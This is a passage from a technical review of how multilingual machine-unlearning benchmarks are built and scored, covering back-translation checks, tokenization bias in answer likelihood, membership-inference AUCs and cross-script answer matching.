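Back-translation lets people check questions in a language they can't read. If "which city" becomes "where" in the Hindi question, the English back-translation will probably also use "where", and a reader can see that the question no longer specifies a city.

Translating the questions back into English can miss errors, because a good translation program tends to produce sensible English even from a bad sentence. It may turn "Grace Feld" back into "Grace Field", the more familiar name. The English then matches the original even though the German question is still wrong. Clumsy grammar usually disappears in the same way.

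This matters most for μ²-Bench, because Hwang and colleagues relied on back-translation for the human part of their check. They started with the possible answers, such as months, jobs and toys. GPT-5.4-mini, a small OpenAI model, translated each one, Google Translate turned it back into English, and GPT-5.4-mini compared the result with the original. The team also wrote a definition for each answer to prevent errors such as translating "March" as a way of walking. They then included the translated answers and the definitions in the prompt for translating the full questions.

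Translating each answer once keeps the wording consistent, but it repeats any mistake. The benchmark has 250 invented people and seven possible childhood toys, so one mistranslated toy would make about 36 answers wrong in that language. In the smallest unlearning test, which removes two people with 20 facts each, one faulty question changes the accuracy for a language by 2.5 percentage points.

The full questions went through the same cycle of back-translation and model comparison. Human annotators then read the English versions and corrected what looked wrong, and the team repeated the whole process until every pair passed. None of the annotators checked the translations as a native speaker, and Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that awkward grammar and unnatural phrasing may remain.

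One of Hwang and colleagues' examples shows what a native speaker would add. A German sentence named *der Drachen* as Matthew Moore's favorite childhood toy, and the English back-translation said "dragon". Hwang and colleagues list this as an error and explain that the word means both a whistle and a dragon. *Drachen* actually means a kite or a dragon, and their list of toys includes both kites and whistles. If the intended answer was a kite, the German was correct and the mistake was in the back-translation. If it was a whistle, the German was wrong because *Drachen* doesn't mean whistle, not because the word is ambiguous.

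Retranslating failed questions until they all pass the check can also let through many bad translations. Suppose a difficult question is translated badly in nine attempts out of ten, and the check accepts every good translation and a fifth of the bad ones. Each attempt then has a 10 percent chance of producing a good translation and an 18 percent chance of producing a bad one that passes, so the accepted translation is bad in 18 cases out of 28, or 64 percent. CLLPU also retranslates failed items, but a human audit follows and would probably expose a large number of such errors.

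### Screening languages that few people can check

Auditors for nine languages are fairly easy to find, but the Cross-Lingual Unlearning Tensor covers 174 language-script pairs, so Skow and colleagues had to rely almost entirely on automatic checks.

To choose a translator, the team first had nine language models translate question-answer pairs from TOFU. A judge model, GPT-5.4, compared each translation with one by NLLB-200, Meta's open translation model for about 200 languages. The judge was not told which translation was which. The team chose GPT-5.2-chat, which had the highest win rate, 94.8 percent. On a five-point scale, its average lead over NLLB-200 was 2.0 points for meaning and 2.5 for fluency, but only 1.0 for names and numbers.

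A high win rate shows that one translator is better than another, but both may still be bad, as Skow and colleagues note. The comparisons covered only 40 languages, so at least 134 of the benchmark's language-script pairs did not affect the choice of translator. The lead was smallest in Igbo, at 1.2 points for meaning and 0.2 for names and numbers.

The judge may also favor translations by a related model. *Global MMLU* used Google Translate because language models tend to prefer their own output. In the Tensor's comparison, the judge and the winner both come from OpenAI. However, DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, finished ahead of six of the eight OpenAI candidates, which suggests that any such preference was not decisive.

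To keep the translation model from altering certain strings, the team replaced them with placeholders such as ZXQPROTECTED000ZXQ and told the model to copy these unchanged. This protects the strings, but the sentences around them may end up ungrammatical in languages such as Finnish, where names take case endings. Placeholders also don't keep every name in its original spelling. Skow and colleagues print a Hindi question in which the author Kalkidan Abera's name appears in Hindi script.

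They then measured the quality of the translations in each language and looked for unusually poor results.

| Measure | What it compares | Cutoff | Languages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMETKiwi score | English text and its translation | Below 0.301 | 0 |
| COMETKiwi difference | Score of the chosen translation minus NLLB's | Below −0.062 | 1 |
| Round-trip chrF++ | Words and character sequences in the original English and the back-translation | Below 42.8 | 4 |
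| Round-trip similarity | Numerical representations of the same two English texts | Below 0.789 | 7 |
| Pair failures | Share of question-answer pairs with a failed or malformed translation record | Above 50% | 19 |

COMETKiwi is a quality estimator, a model trained on human ratings to score a translation without a correct version to compare it with. It can therefore score any of the 174 languages, but a score is useful only if it agrees with how speakers of the language would rate the translation. High-quality evaluation data is scarce for under-resourced languages, as Skow and colleagues note, so the estimator has had the least testing in these languages, where the translations most need checking.

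The round-trip measures avoid this difficulty by comparing English with English, using NLLB for the back-translation. A low score may mean that the translation is bad or that NLLB translates poorly from that language. A high score doesn't guarantee that the question is right either. Across 54 languages the median chrF++ was 69.5 out of 100, so considerable rewording is normal. A harmless change, such as "where" for "in which city", leaves most of a sentence intact, but so does an error, such as Porto for Lisbon. Both measures detect garbled text better than they detect small changes that make a right answer wrong.

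The first four cutoffs are relative to the other languages. For each measure, Skow and colleagues take the median across languages and subtract three times a standardized measure of the typical distance from it. The median COMETKiwi score was 0.768, but the scores varied so much that the cutoff was only 0.301, and no language fell below it. A language could have passed with less than half the median score. Cutoffs like these can be used to find languages that are much worse than the rest, but not to tell whether the rest are good enough.

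Nineteen languages exceeded the fifth cutoff, which is absolute. This did not affect which languages were excluded, because the team excluded a language only if it was an outlier on at least two of the other four measures. Seven languages were outliers on at least one of those four, so at least 12 of the 19 languages with widespread failures were outliers on none of them.

Under the rule, Skow and colleagues excluded four languages from teaching the facts: Chokwe, Dyula, Fon and Tosk Albanian. They kept all four in the benchmark as test languages.

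The main results require a minimum level of access, which limits the effect of bad translations because a language with unintelligible questions would usually fall below that minimum. But a translation fault in a single language can still determine the results for the worst language, meaning the one that kept the most access. Under RMU, the worst language is most often Russian or English. Poor translation is unlikely to explain this, because English questions need no translation and translators handle Russian well. It is harder to rule out for Kamba, a low-resource language that was the worst in four of the 70 models under SimNPO.

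### Literal or natural questions

A correct translation may still differ from the question a native speaker would ask. Xiang and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Flash to translate TOFU into Chinese, German, Russian and Turkish, and they defend keeping the versions closely parallel. They argue that if one language had vaguer or more complicated questions, a difference in scores could come from the wording instead of the unlearning. They add that some multilingual documents contain the same sensitive information in parallel form.

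The case against strict translation is that test questions should resemble what people type. *Spanish and LLM Benchmarks* recommends that experts revise translated tests and, ideally, adapt them to the language. A German speaker might well ask "Wo ist Helena Vasqueira geboren?" ("Where was Helena Vasqueira born?") and expect the name of a city. Under CLLPU's rules, this would be a faulty translation of "in which city" because "Portugal" would also be a valid answer. Asking for the city explicitly makes answers easier to score, but fewer people would phrase the question that way.

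Literal translation may also make comparisons between languages unfair, because the translated questions follow English phrasing. If a model recalls facts more readily when a question sounds natural, a literally translated test will understate how much the model still reveals in German or Hindi. The effect will probably be greater in languages whose grammar differs more from English.

Parallel questions are better for comparing how far an unlearning method carries over to German and to Hindi. But to find out whether German speakers can still get a Munich resident's address from a model, it would be better to have German speakers write the questions. The multilingual unlearning studies described here use translated questions or texts, including human-translated news in one test by Skow and colleagues, so they can't show how much the choice between translated and natively written questions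 affects the results.

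## Evidence from the probability of the correct answer

Researchers calculate residual access from the probability the model assigns to the correct answer, which they can measure without having the model write anything. They can therefore use it even in languages the model writes badly.

### How to compute answer likelihood

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each point it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To measure answer likelihood, researchers feed the model the question followed by the correct answer and record the probability of each answer token given the text before it. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole answer. Longer answers tend to have smaller products, so Maini and colleagues correct for length by taking the geometric mean, P(answer | question)^(1/n), where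 n is the number of tokens in the answer. Skow and colleagues and Hwang and colleagues do the same.

Suppose the tokenizer splits "Lisbon" into two tokens, "Lis" and "bon". If an unlearned model gives these tokens probabilities of 0.0625 and 0.8, the whole answer has a probability of 0.05 and a likelihood of √0.05, or about 0.22.

Tokenizers often break unfamiliar scripts into much smaller pieces, so the Hindi spelling लिस्बन might become eight tokens. Suppose the first two again have probabilities of 0.0625 and 0.8, and the other six are almost certain because they only complete the word. The whole answer still has a probability of 0.05, but its likelihood is now the eighth root of that probability, 0.69.

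### Why the averages differ between languages

The table extends this example to three models, each of which gives the whole answer the same probability in both languages.

| | Probability of the whole answer | Likelihood in English (2 tokens) | Likelihood in Hindi (8 tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned model | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.92 |
| Unlearned model | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Reference model | 0.001 | 0.03 | 0.42 |
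| Residual access | | 0.28 | 0.54 |

Subtracting the reference score doesn't remove the effect of token count. Residual access is almost twice as high in Hindi, although only the number of tokens differs. Whenever the unlearned model's probability lies between those of the other two models, residual access rises with the number of tokens. The effect is smaller for full sentences, which are long in every language. With the same three probabilities, residual access is 0.56 for a 10-token answer and 0.60 for a 25-token answer. Using the logarithm of the probability in the formula would give 0.63 for any number of tokens.

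This bias could make models appear to retain more than they do in some of the Tensor's low-resource languages, because tokenizers tend to split text in those languages into many pieces. It is unlikely to explain why English was the worst language for ten of the models unlearned with RMU, since tokenizers usually split English into few pieces.

The number of tokens in the answer also affects which languages enter the comparison. Skow and colleagues require the fine-tuned model's likelihood to be at least 0.10 and at least 0.05 higher than the reference model's. A likelihood of 0.10 corresponds to a whole-answer probability of 1 in 100 for a two-token answer and 1 in 100 million for an eight-token answer.

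*Apples to Apples?* (2026) measured this kind of bias with 50 small models, each trained on one of ten languages with one of five vocabulary sizes. Texts with more tokens tended to have a lower loss per token, with a rank correlation of −0.93. Dividing by bytes, the units in which computers store text, has a similar problem. "Lisbon" takes 6 bytes and लिस्बन takes 18, so the same total probability gives a third of the loss per byte in Hindi. In the experiment, the correlation between the number of bytes and the loss per byte was −0.94. The total loss on sentences with the same meaning had no significant correlation with the number of tokens, bytes or characters.

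*Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) also describes totals over parallel sentences as arguably fairer across languages. But a total depends on the wording of each translation. *Form and Meaning in Intrinsic Multilingual Evaluations* (2026) found a consistent order of languages for only about half of its samples.

Comparisons between models with different tokenizers can be misleading even within one language. In *Evaluating Dedicated Monolingual and Joint Multilingual Causal Models for Dravidian Languages* (2026), a multilingual model had a better perplexity (the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so lower is better) than a Telugu-only model, at 39.7 against 42.3. But the Telugu-only model was better when measured in bits per byte, at 0.373 against 0.409. Bytes are a more useful unit here because both models are scored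 on the same text, although *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) cites a benchmark whose makers consider measuring per byte only a partial correction. The three model families in the Tensor have different tokenizers, so a likelihood of 0.4 doesn't mean the same thing in all of them.

The safest comparison is between the fine-tuned, reference and unlearned versions of one model, on the same answers in the same language.

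### The score covers one written form

Answer likelihood measures the probability of one string of text. If unlearning a person's birthplace makes "Lisbon" less likely and "Lisboa" more likely, the score falls even though the model still reveals the birthplace.

Hwang and colleagues found such a shift in μ²-Bench. One of their invented people, Terrance Costa, is afraid of wolves. When asked in English what he fears, the fine-tuned Gemma 3 answered "wolves". After unlearning with NPO, the most probable word was *lobos*, Spanish for "wolves", although the model had never learned the fact in Spanish. The English answer had become less likely, but a reader could still learn the fact from the Spanish one. The benchmark is especially prone to this problem because its translators had to use one fixed term for each answer, even where a synonym would also be correct.

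Probabilities over all possible answers sum to one, so lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of others. *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs* (2025) calls the resulting shift toward rephrasings the squeezing effect. Under NPO, probability stayed concentrated in close paraphrases of the forgotten answer, and the model's replies were much closer in meaning to that answer than a retrained model's. Gradient ascent also moved probability to likely alternatives at first, but with further training their probabilities collapsed too.

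Scoring a paraphrase of the correct answer instead of the original wording doesn't necessarily help. Maini and colleagues use a paraphrase in TOFU because training may have inflated the probability of the original wording. Their truth ratio divides the likelihood of wrong answers by that of the paraphrased correct answer. They then test whether the unlearned and reference models have similar ratios. Forget quality is the base-10 logarithm of the test's p-value, so zero is the best score.

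Cho, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Specific Unlearning Metrics Can Hide the Truth*, used gradient ascent to remove 1 percent of the TOFU authors from Llama 3.1. Forget quality, measured on paraphrased answers, improved from −20.73 to −5.03, but the model still repeated some of the original answers word for word, including that one author's father was a florist and his mother a game developer. Forget quality was −31.05 when measured on the original answers, so unlearning had affected the paraphrases more than the sentences it was meant to remove.

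Cho and colleagues' alternative, FADE, uses answers sampled from the models instead of a fixed correct answer. The unlearned and reference models each write 100 answers to every question, and FADE measures how much the two models differ in the probability they assign to those answers. If the unlearned model often answered *lobos*, that answer would appear in the sample. But gibberish also raises the FADE score, so a high score shows that the models differ, not that the unlearned model still knows the fact. Cho and colleagues tested FADE on English TOFU, not on translated questions.

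### Similar probabilities, different answers

The μ²-Bench results for two people the model was made to forget show how far likelihood and written answers can differ. Each row of the table covers 160 answers (20 facts about each of the two people, in four teaching languages). A judge model decided whether each written answer stated the fact. Before unlearning, both scores were above 99 percent in every row.

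| Model | Teaching languages | Method | Average likelihood | Answers judged correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | LingTea | 45.32% | 91.88% |
| Gemma 3 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | Gradient difference | 45.07% | 74.38% |
| Qwen2.5 | English, German, Indonesian, Afrikaans | LingTea | 41.86% | 43.12% |
| Qwen2.5 | Chinese, Greek, Macedonian, Thai | LingTea | 42.86% | 14.37% |

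The likelihoods differ by at most four percentage points, but the number of correct answers ranges from 23 to 147. In the first row, LingTea more than halved the likelihood, but the model still revealed nearly every fact. In the last row, both scores fell sharply. The other three methods gave the same pattern for Qwen in those languages, with likelihoods between 39 and 51 percent and at most 16 percent of answers judged correct.

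Part of the explanation may be that the expected answers are full sentences, such as "Danielle Johnson's favorite instrument is the violin." Suppose this sentence has ten tokens and a length-normalized likelihood of 0.45, so its total probability is about 0.0003. After unlearning, one model might rarely begin with this wording but still give "violin" a probability near 1 when the preceding words are supplied. Another might begin as it did before unlearning but give "violin" a probability of 0.0003. Both models have the same likelihood for the sentence, although only the first retains the fact about the instrument.

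The fixed wording can also hide real forgetting. *ReLearn* (2025) warns that averaging token probabilities can mask problems when some tokens have high probability. A model that knows the sentence pattern and guesses evenly among the benchmark's seven possible instruments would have a likelihood of (1/7)^(1/10), or 0.82. By this estimate, a score of 0.45 is well below what a model would get if it simply didn't know the fact, so the low scores may partly reflect suppression of the sentence itself.

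A correct word can also lose much of its probability and still be the most likely word, which would keep the written answer correct. For Qwen, some of the drop in correct answers may come from damage to the model, since the judge's instructions also reject garbled replies. Reporting the probability of "violin" separately from the rest of the sentence would help distinguish these explanations.

### Extraction strength

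Skow and colleagues also report extraction strength, which measures how much of the correct answer a model can complete from its beginning. Researchers find the earliest point in the answer from which every remaining token is the model's first choice. The score is the share of the answer's tokens after that point.

Suppose a model has forgotten where Helena Vasqueira was born, and the sentence "Helena Vasqueira was born in Lisbon." has ten tokens. Given everything up to "Lis", the model can still add "bon" and the full stop, so its extraction strength is 2/10, or 0.2. In Hindi, the city comes before the verb. If the Hindi sentence has 24 tokens, with eight for the city and four after it, a model that needs only the first token of the city's name can complete the remaining 11, for a score of 11/24, or 0.46. Both models have forgotten the city, but word order and tokenization make the Hindi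 score more than twice the English one.

Comparisons within one model family are more reliable than comparisons across families. When Skow and colleagues replaced three comparison sets of source languages with the set chosen by COVER, Tiny Aya's extraction strength fell from 0.257 to 0.232, and the share of its written answers that gave the whole fact fell from 29.4 to 25.6 percent. Both measures also fell for Qwen and Llama. But with the comparison sets, Llama had lower extraction strength than Qwen (0.216 against 0.243) even though it gave the whole fact slightly more often (28.5 against 27.3 percent).

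Extraction strength also requires an exact match, so it misses synonyms and answers in another language.

### Membership inference

A membership inference attack tries to tell from a model's probabilities whether an example was in its training data. In CLLPU, Shao and colleagues compare the facts to forget with similar facts that the model was never taught. They use four scores:

- Loss is the average log probability of the answer's tokens, which is the logarithm of answer likelihood.
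- Min-K% averages only the least probable tokens, in this case the lowest 40 percent.
- Min-K%++ does the same after adjusting each token's score for the model's other options at that point.
- Zlib divides the average log probability by the size of the answer text in bytes after compression, to allow for some texts being more predictable than others.

The result is an AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen taught fact scores higher than a randomly chosen untaught one. An AUC of 1 means the attack always ranks them correctly, and 0.5 means it does no better than chance.

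| Model | Loss | Min-K% | Min-K%++ | Zlib |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.97 |
| Reference | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.44 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.50 | 0.49 | 0.50 | 0.43 |
| SimNPO | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| NPO | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.23 |

An AUC below 0.5 means that the forgotten answers tend to have lower scores than answers the model never learned. NPO's AUC of 0.20 does not indicate better forgetting than an AUC of 0.5, because anyone who suspected unlearning could reverse the ranking and identify the forgotten facts as well as with an AUC of 0.80.

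The reference model's AUC is a better target than the 0.5 that Shao and colleagues use. The reference model was never taught either group of facts, so its AUCs of 0.44 to 0.48 suggest that the forget-set answers are slightly harder to predict than the other group's. When AUC is computed from loss, SimNPO's is 0.05 from the reference model's and 0.08 from 0.5.

An AUC close to the reference model's can still be misleading. Gradient ascent has AUCs near 0.5, but it also cut accuracy on a general reading test from 81 to 56 percent. A model may stop separating taught facts from untaught ones because it gives all these answers very low probabilities. In μ²-Bench, Hwang and colleagues report the AUC as a percentage difference from the reference model's. For LingTea on Gemma, this difference shrank from −107.90 before unlearning to −1.07 in the case where 92 percent of answers were still correct.

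An AUC is less sensitive to script than a raw likelihood, because the attack compares answers within one language. The individual scores still depend on how the text is split into tokens. For the two-token "Lisbon", Min-K% uses only the less likely token, which has a log probability of −2.77. For the eight-token लिस्बन, it averages the three least likely tokens, two of which are easy to predict, and gives about −1.0. Zlib's divisor depends on the number of bytes, which is usually larger for Hindi. Even within a language, these effects can change how answers of different lengths rank. CLLPU's attacks also cover only the language used for unlearning, so their AUCs don't show whether the fact remains detectable in the other nine languages.

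### When likelihood is the better measure

Likelihood can show changes too small to alter a written answer. When Hwang and colleagues used gradient difference to remove knowledge of six people from Gemma, the average likelihood in the first group of teaching languages fell from 99.99 to 79.84 percent, but the judge still accepted every answer. Likelihood is therefore useful for tracking progress during unlearning, as in the Tensor's stopping rule, though a fall of 20 points doesn't mean that a fifth of the facts have been forgotten.

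The probability of the correct answer is also useful where the model writes poorly. In the held-out languages of μ²-Bench's second version, the fine-tuned Qwen gave a correct written answer to only 27 percent of the questions about the two people to be forgotten. This leaves little room to measure a further loss from written answers, but the average likelihood was 47 percent and has more room to fall. Some of that 47 percent may come from predictable wording, so the reference score still has to be subtracted.

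If the correct answer has a much higher likelihood under the model than under the reference model, that is good evidence that some trace of the fact remains, provided both models handle the sentence pattern equally well. A low likelihood is much weaker evidence of forgetting, because the model may assign more probability to another wording of the same answer.

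## Scoring written answers across scripts and languages

Users read a model's written answers, not its probabilities, so in most studies researchers also let the model answer freely and then judge whether each answer states the fact. In English, the main difficulty is that a correct answer may be worded differently from the expected one. In other languages, it may also differ in script, spelling, grammatical ending or numerals, and an unlearned model may not answer in the language of the question.

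### One correct answer in several forms

The simplest scorers compare text. Exact match gives 1 if the model's answer is identical to the expected answer and 0 otherwise. ROUGE-L finds the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, with gaps allowed. It divides the length of that series by the number of words in each answer and takes the harmonic mean of the two results. chrF compares sequences of one to six characters in a similar way, but gives more weight to how much of the expected answer the model reproduced.

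The table applies these scorers to Helena Vasqueira's birthplace, Lisbon, and to an invented birth date of March 15, 1962. The first five answers are correct and the last two are wrong.

| What differs | Expected answer | Model's answer | Exact match | ROUGE-L | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | लिस्बन | लिस्बन | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Spelling | लिस्बन | लिज़्बन | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |
| Script or language | लिस्बन | Lisbon | 0 | 0 | 0 |
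| Case ending | Лиссабон | Лиссабоне | 0 | 0 | 0.96 |
| Numerals | 15 मार्च 1962 | १५ मार्च १९६२ | 0 | 0.33 | 0.26 |
| Wrong year | 15 मार्च 1962 | 15 मार्च 1963 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.88 |
| Wrong city (Porto) | लिस्बन | पोर्टो | 0 | 0 | 0.03 |

Exact match accepts only an answer identical to the reference. chrF handles case endings well, which helps in Russian, Turkish or Finnish, but it scores a wrong year far higher than the right date written in Hindi numerals. None of the three metrics gives any credit for the right city written in another script.

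ROUGE-L can be even less reliable for full sentences, where a wrong answer can score higher than a correct one. Suppose the expected Russian answer is "Хелена Васкейра родилась в Лиссабоне" ("Helena Vasqueira was born in Lisbon"). The same sentence with Porto as the city scores 0.8, because four of its five words match. "Её место рождения — Лиссабон" ("Her birthplace is Lisbon") is correct but scores 0, because none of its words match. Even the city's name has a different ending.

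Three other kinds of scorer compare meaning. Embedding similarity turns both texts into lists of numbers and measures how close the lists are. An inference model predicts whether one text follows from the other, and a judge model checks whether the reply contains the fact. All three can accept every correct form in the table if the model behind them handles both languages and scripts. Their mistakes are harder to predict than those of a text comparison.

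### What normalization can fix

Many mismatches disappear if a program converts both texts to a standard form before comparing them. The first step is Unicode normalization, because computers can store the same letter in more than one way. The ज़ in लिज़्बन may be a single character or a ज followed by a separate dot, and an exact comparison treats these as different. Unicode's standard forms turn both into the same sequence. Two of those forms also convert the wide digits common in Japanese text (１９６２) into ordinary ones, but not Hindi or Arabic digits, which need a separate conversion.

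Removing accents and other marks is riskier. It helps in Arabic, where writers usually leave out the marks for short vowels, but in German it merges *schon* ("already") with *schön* ("beautiful"). In Hindi, a common shortcut deletes every character that Unicode classes as a nonspacing mark, including some vowels, so कुल ("total") becomes कल ("yesterday" or "tomorrow").

Handling case endings requires a lemmatizer, a program that reduces each word to its dictionary form, for example Лиссабоне to Лиссабон. Good lemmatizers exist for relatively few languages, and they may mishandle invented surnames, which aren't in any dictionary.

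An alias list contains the acceptable answers. For the Hindi question, it might include लिस्बन, लिज़्बन, Lisbon, Lisboa and Lissabon. The list misses any form its makers didn't think of, and searching for an alias anywhere in the reply creates false matches. For example, "She was not born in Lisbon" would match "Lisbon". A search for *Rom*, the German name of Rome, would also match *Roman*, the German word for a novel, which is likely to appear in an answer about a writer.

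Transliteration tables convert one script into another letter by letter, but they often fail to restore the original spelling of a foreign name. Skow and colleagues print one question in Hindi script and again in Latin letters, and the author Kalkidan Abera becomes "Kālkidān Aberā" in the second version. Removing the accents repairs that name but would not repair वास्केइरा, which comes back as something like "Vaskeira" instead of "Vasqueira". People who type Hindi in Latin letters also don't follow one standard. The printed question begins "Mujhē batāiē" ("tell me"), which many Hindi speakers would type as "mujhe bataiye".

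These choices can change published scores. Shao and colleagues normalize answers before computing exact match in CLLPU, but they don't list the steps. Their translations follow each language's conventions for names, dates and numbers, so an Arabic or Bengali reference answer may have local digits where the model writes 1962, or the reverse. The normalization code determines whether such an answer counts as remembered, and readers can't tell from the paper how it treats digits.

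### Where one word ends

ROUGE-L compares words, but Chinese and Thai don't put spaces between them. Google's `rouge_score`, a widely used Python package, is designed for English by default and keeps only the letters a to z and the digits 0 to 9. A Chinese, Thai or Arabic answer with none of these characters becomes empty and scores 0 even against itself. German loses less, though *schön* becomes two words, "sch" and "n". Shao and colleagues must have used a different setting or tool, because their fine-tuned model averages 0.766 over ten languages, half of which don't use the Latin alphabet.

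Splitting the text at spaces is the simplest alternative, but it also treats languages unequally. An example comes from Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning*, an earlier study by some of the μ²-Bench researchers. They invented 40 people and wrote seven questions about each in English, German, Chinese, Korean and Russian. Each answer fills a gap in a fixed sentence, such as "This person works as a nurse." They taught Llama 2 and Qwen2 all the facts in all five languages until both models answered almost perfectly, then tried to remove some of the facts using only English examples. For a third model, Llama 3.1, the five languages were English, German, Hindi, Spanish and Thai.

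The table gives scores on the forgotten facts after gradient ascent, for Llama 3.1 in Thai and for Llama 2 in the other languages. The last column, derived from the two before it, is the average ROUGE-L of the answers that were not exact matches.

| Language | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Average ROUGE-L of the inexact answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| Thai | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
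| Korean | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| Russian | 0.64 | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| German | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.79 |
| English | 0.36 | 0.87 | 0.80 |

The pattern is what one would expect from a program that splits text at spaces. The Chinese sentences have no spaces, so each counts as one word that is entirely right or wrong. The Thai sentences have a single space, just before the missing detail, so a wrong detail leaves one of the two words correct. In English, most of the words still match when the job or religion is wrong. The same mistake therefore lowers the score by a full point in Chinese, half a point in Thai and about a fifth of a point in English. Anyone who compared the raw ROUGE-L scores would conclude that Llama 2 had forgotten far more in Chinese than in English, although it gave the exact answer more often in Chinese.

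Residual access can remove this kind of inequality. Suppose that, in a given language, right answers score *a* on average and wrong answers score *b*. A model that answers a share *p* of the questions correctly then scores b + (a − b)p on average. The subtractions in the residual access formula remove *b* and the division removes (a − b), so the result is the same as with perfect grading. This works only if *a* and *b* are the same for the fine-tuned, reference and unlearned models.

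### Answers in the wrong language

Unlearning can change the language in which a model answers. After English-only unlearning, Qwen2 replied to almost every question in Chinese, whichever language the question was in. An answer such as 这个人毕业于大学 ("This person graduated from university") shares no words with the expected English sentence, so it scores 0 on exact match and ROUGE-L even if it is true.

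The next table shows Qwen2's scores on the facts it was supposed to forget. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged the answers and was instructed to accept a correct answer in any language.

| Language of the question | Exact match | ROUGE-L | Share the judge accepted | Language-mixing score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 0 |
| English | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 100 |
| German | 0 | 0 | 0.43 | 100 |
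| Korean | 0 | 0 | 0.64 | 95.7 |
| Russian | 0 | 0 | 0.36 | 100 |

Forgetting looks perfect in four languages when scored by exact match, but the judge found the fact in more than a third of the answers in each. The text comparisons are just as misleading for the facts that Qwen2 was supposed to keep. Exact match on those facts is 0.01 or less outside Chinese, which suggests a badly damaged model, but the judge accepted at least 90 percent of the answers in each language.

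However, the test seems to have only 14 questions per language, because all the scores on forgotten facts are multiples of one fourteenth. The Russian result is therefore based on five answers, some of which could be guesses. The seven questions about each person include gender, with two possible values, and religion and education, with three each. Guessing at random among the values in the dataset would be right about 20 percent of the time. If a reference model also scored 20 percent, the same English answers from Qwen2 would give a residual access of 0.29 according to the judge, which indicates a leak, and −0.25 according to exact match, which indicates excessive forgetting.

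The language-mixing score, which Hwang and colleagues call N-Mix, measures how much of an answer is in the wrong language. A program cuts the answer into overlapping fragments (n-grams, with n from three to six) and identifies the language of each one. The score is the percentage of fragments that are not in the language of the question, averaged over the four fragment lengths. Hwang and colleagues use fragments because language detectors can fail on short or mixed sentences. They left out fragments of one or two units because detection was unstable at those lengths. To check the method, they scored the correct answers from their own dataset. The scores were near 0 when the question and answer were in the same language and near 100 when they were in different languages.

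N-Mix, averaged over the five question languages, was 79.1 for Qwen2 and 0.3 for Llama 2, which was trained mostly on English data. Llama 3.1 fell in between. It scored 99.1 on English questions, which it tended to answer in Spanish, but 9.4 on German questions and less than 1 on the rest.

Hwang and colleagues suggest that because unlearning penalizes the English words of the answer, a model that represents two languages similarly can avoid the penalty by switching to equivalent words in the other. Three results fit this explanation. Chinese was closest to English in Qwen2's first layer, and Spanish was closest in Llama 3.1's, though German was nearly as close (0.93 against 0.94). Unlearning in all five languages reduced the average N-Mix to 0.4 for Qwen2 and 0.5 for Llama 3.1. Models that had learned the facts only in English hardly switched language.

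This explanation is incomplete, because Qwen2 also answered German and Russian questions in Chinese, although the unlearning examples never penalized German or Russian wording. Gradient difference trained the model to keep answering questions about the retained people in English, but the model answered those in Chinese too. The training seems to have changed which language the model generally answers in, beyond suppressing the words of the forgotten answers.

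A leak through another language can leave the N-Mix score low, because a single foreign word hardly affects it. In μ²-Bench, for example, the Spanish *lobos* replaced "wolves" inside an English sentence. If the whole reply were "Terrance Costa is afraid of lobos", most of its fragments would still be English. Its ROUGE-L score would be 0.83, the same as for the wrong answer "Terrance Costa is afraid of snakes". Hwang and colleagues cite the *lobos* case as a reason to score meaning, and μ²-Bench uses GPT-4o-mini to compare each reply with the expected answer.

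Wrong-language answers are less common in the Tensor. When Skow and colleagues unlearned facts in three of a model's six teaching languages, their judge flagged 6.5 to 12.9 percent of answers as being in the wrong language, depending on the model and the choice of languages. English-only gradient ascent on a model that learned everything in five languages may be close to the worst case. But even a 10 percent rate is enough to distort a comparison between methods if one causes more language switching than the other.

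### How close a wrong answer can come

Embedding similarity can in principle compare answers across languages, since a good multilingual embedding places "wolves" and *lobos* close together. But it also places related wrong answers close to the correct one. Shao and colleagues compute the similarity as the cosine of the angle between two embeddings from BGE-M3, a multilingual embedding model.

After gradient ascent in CLLPU, exact match in the source language was 0.007, but embedding similarity was still 0.33. An appendix describes such cases as clear semantic signals that remain when the exact answer is gone, but CLLPU warns in its main results against reading 0.33 as a third of the knowledge surviving. The warning is right, because 0.33 is probably about what this measure gives a useless answer. Gradient ascent left the same similarity on the facts the model was meant to keep, where ROUGE-L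 had fallen to 0.02. CLLPU also pairs facts to forget with matched facts to keep, and the two expected answers in a pair already have an average similarity of 0.48 to 0.50, compared with the reference model's score of 0.57.

Subtracting the reference score makes the scorers comparable. The table uses CLLPU's averages for languages other than the source language. The judge's figures come only from models unlearned in English, because judging every run would have cost too much.

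| Scorer | Fine-tuned | Reference | SimNPO | Gradient ascent | Residual access, SimNPO | Residual access, gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.700 | 0.074 | 0.065 | 0.012 | −0.01 | −0.10 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.766 | 0.208 | 0.164 | 0.044 | −0.08 | −0.29 |
| Embedding similarity | 0.873 | 0.568 | 0.552 | 0.340 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Judge model | 0.768 | 0.130 | 0.091 | 0.000 | −0.06 | −0.20 |

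For SimNPO, the raw scores range from 0.065 to 0.552, but residual access is close to zero on all four measures. For gradient ascent, residual access differs widely across the measures. Its answers are worse than ordinary wrong answers, so they score below the reference model's wrong answers on ROUGE-L and embedding similarity, and the condition for comparing scorers no longer holds. Exact match shows little of this damage because it cannot fall below 0, so residual access here cannot fall below −0.12 however bad the answers become.

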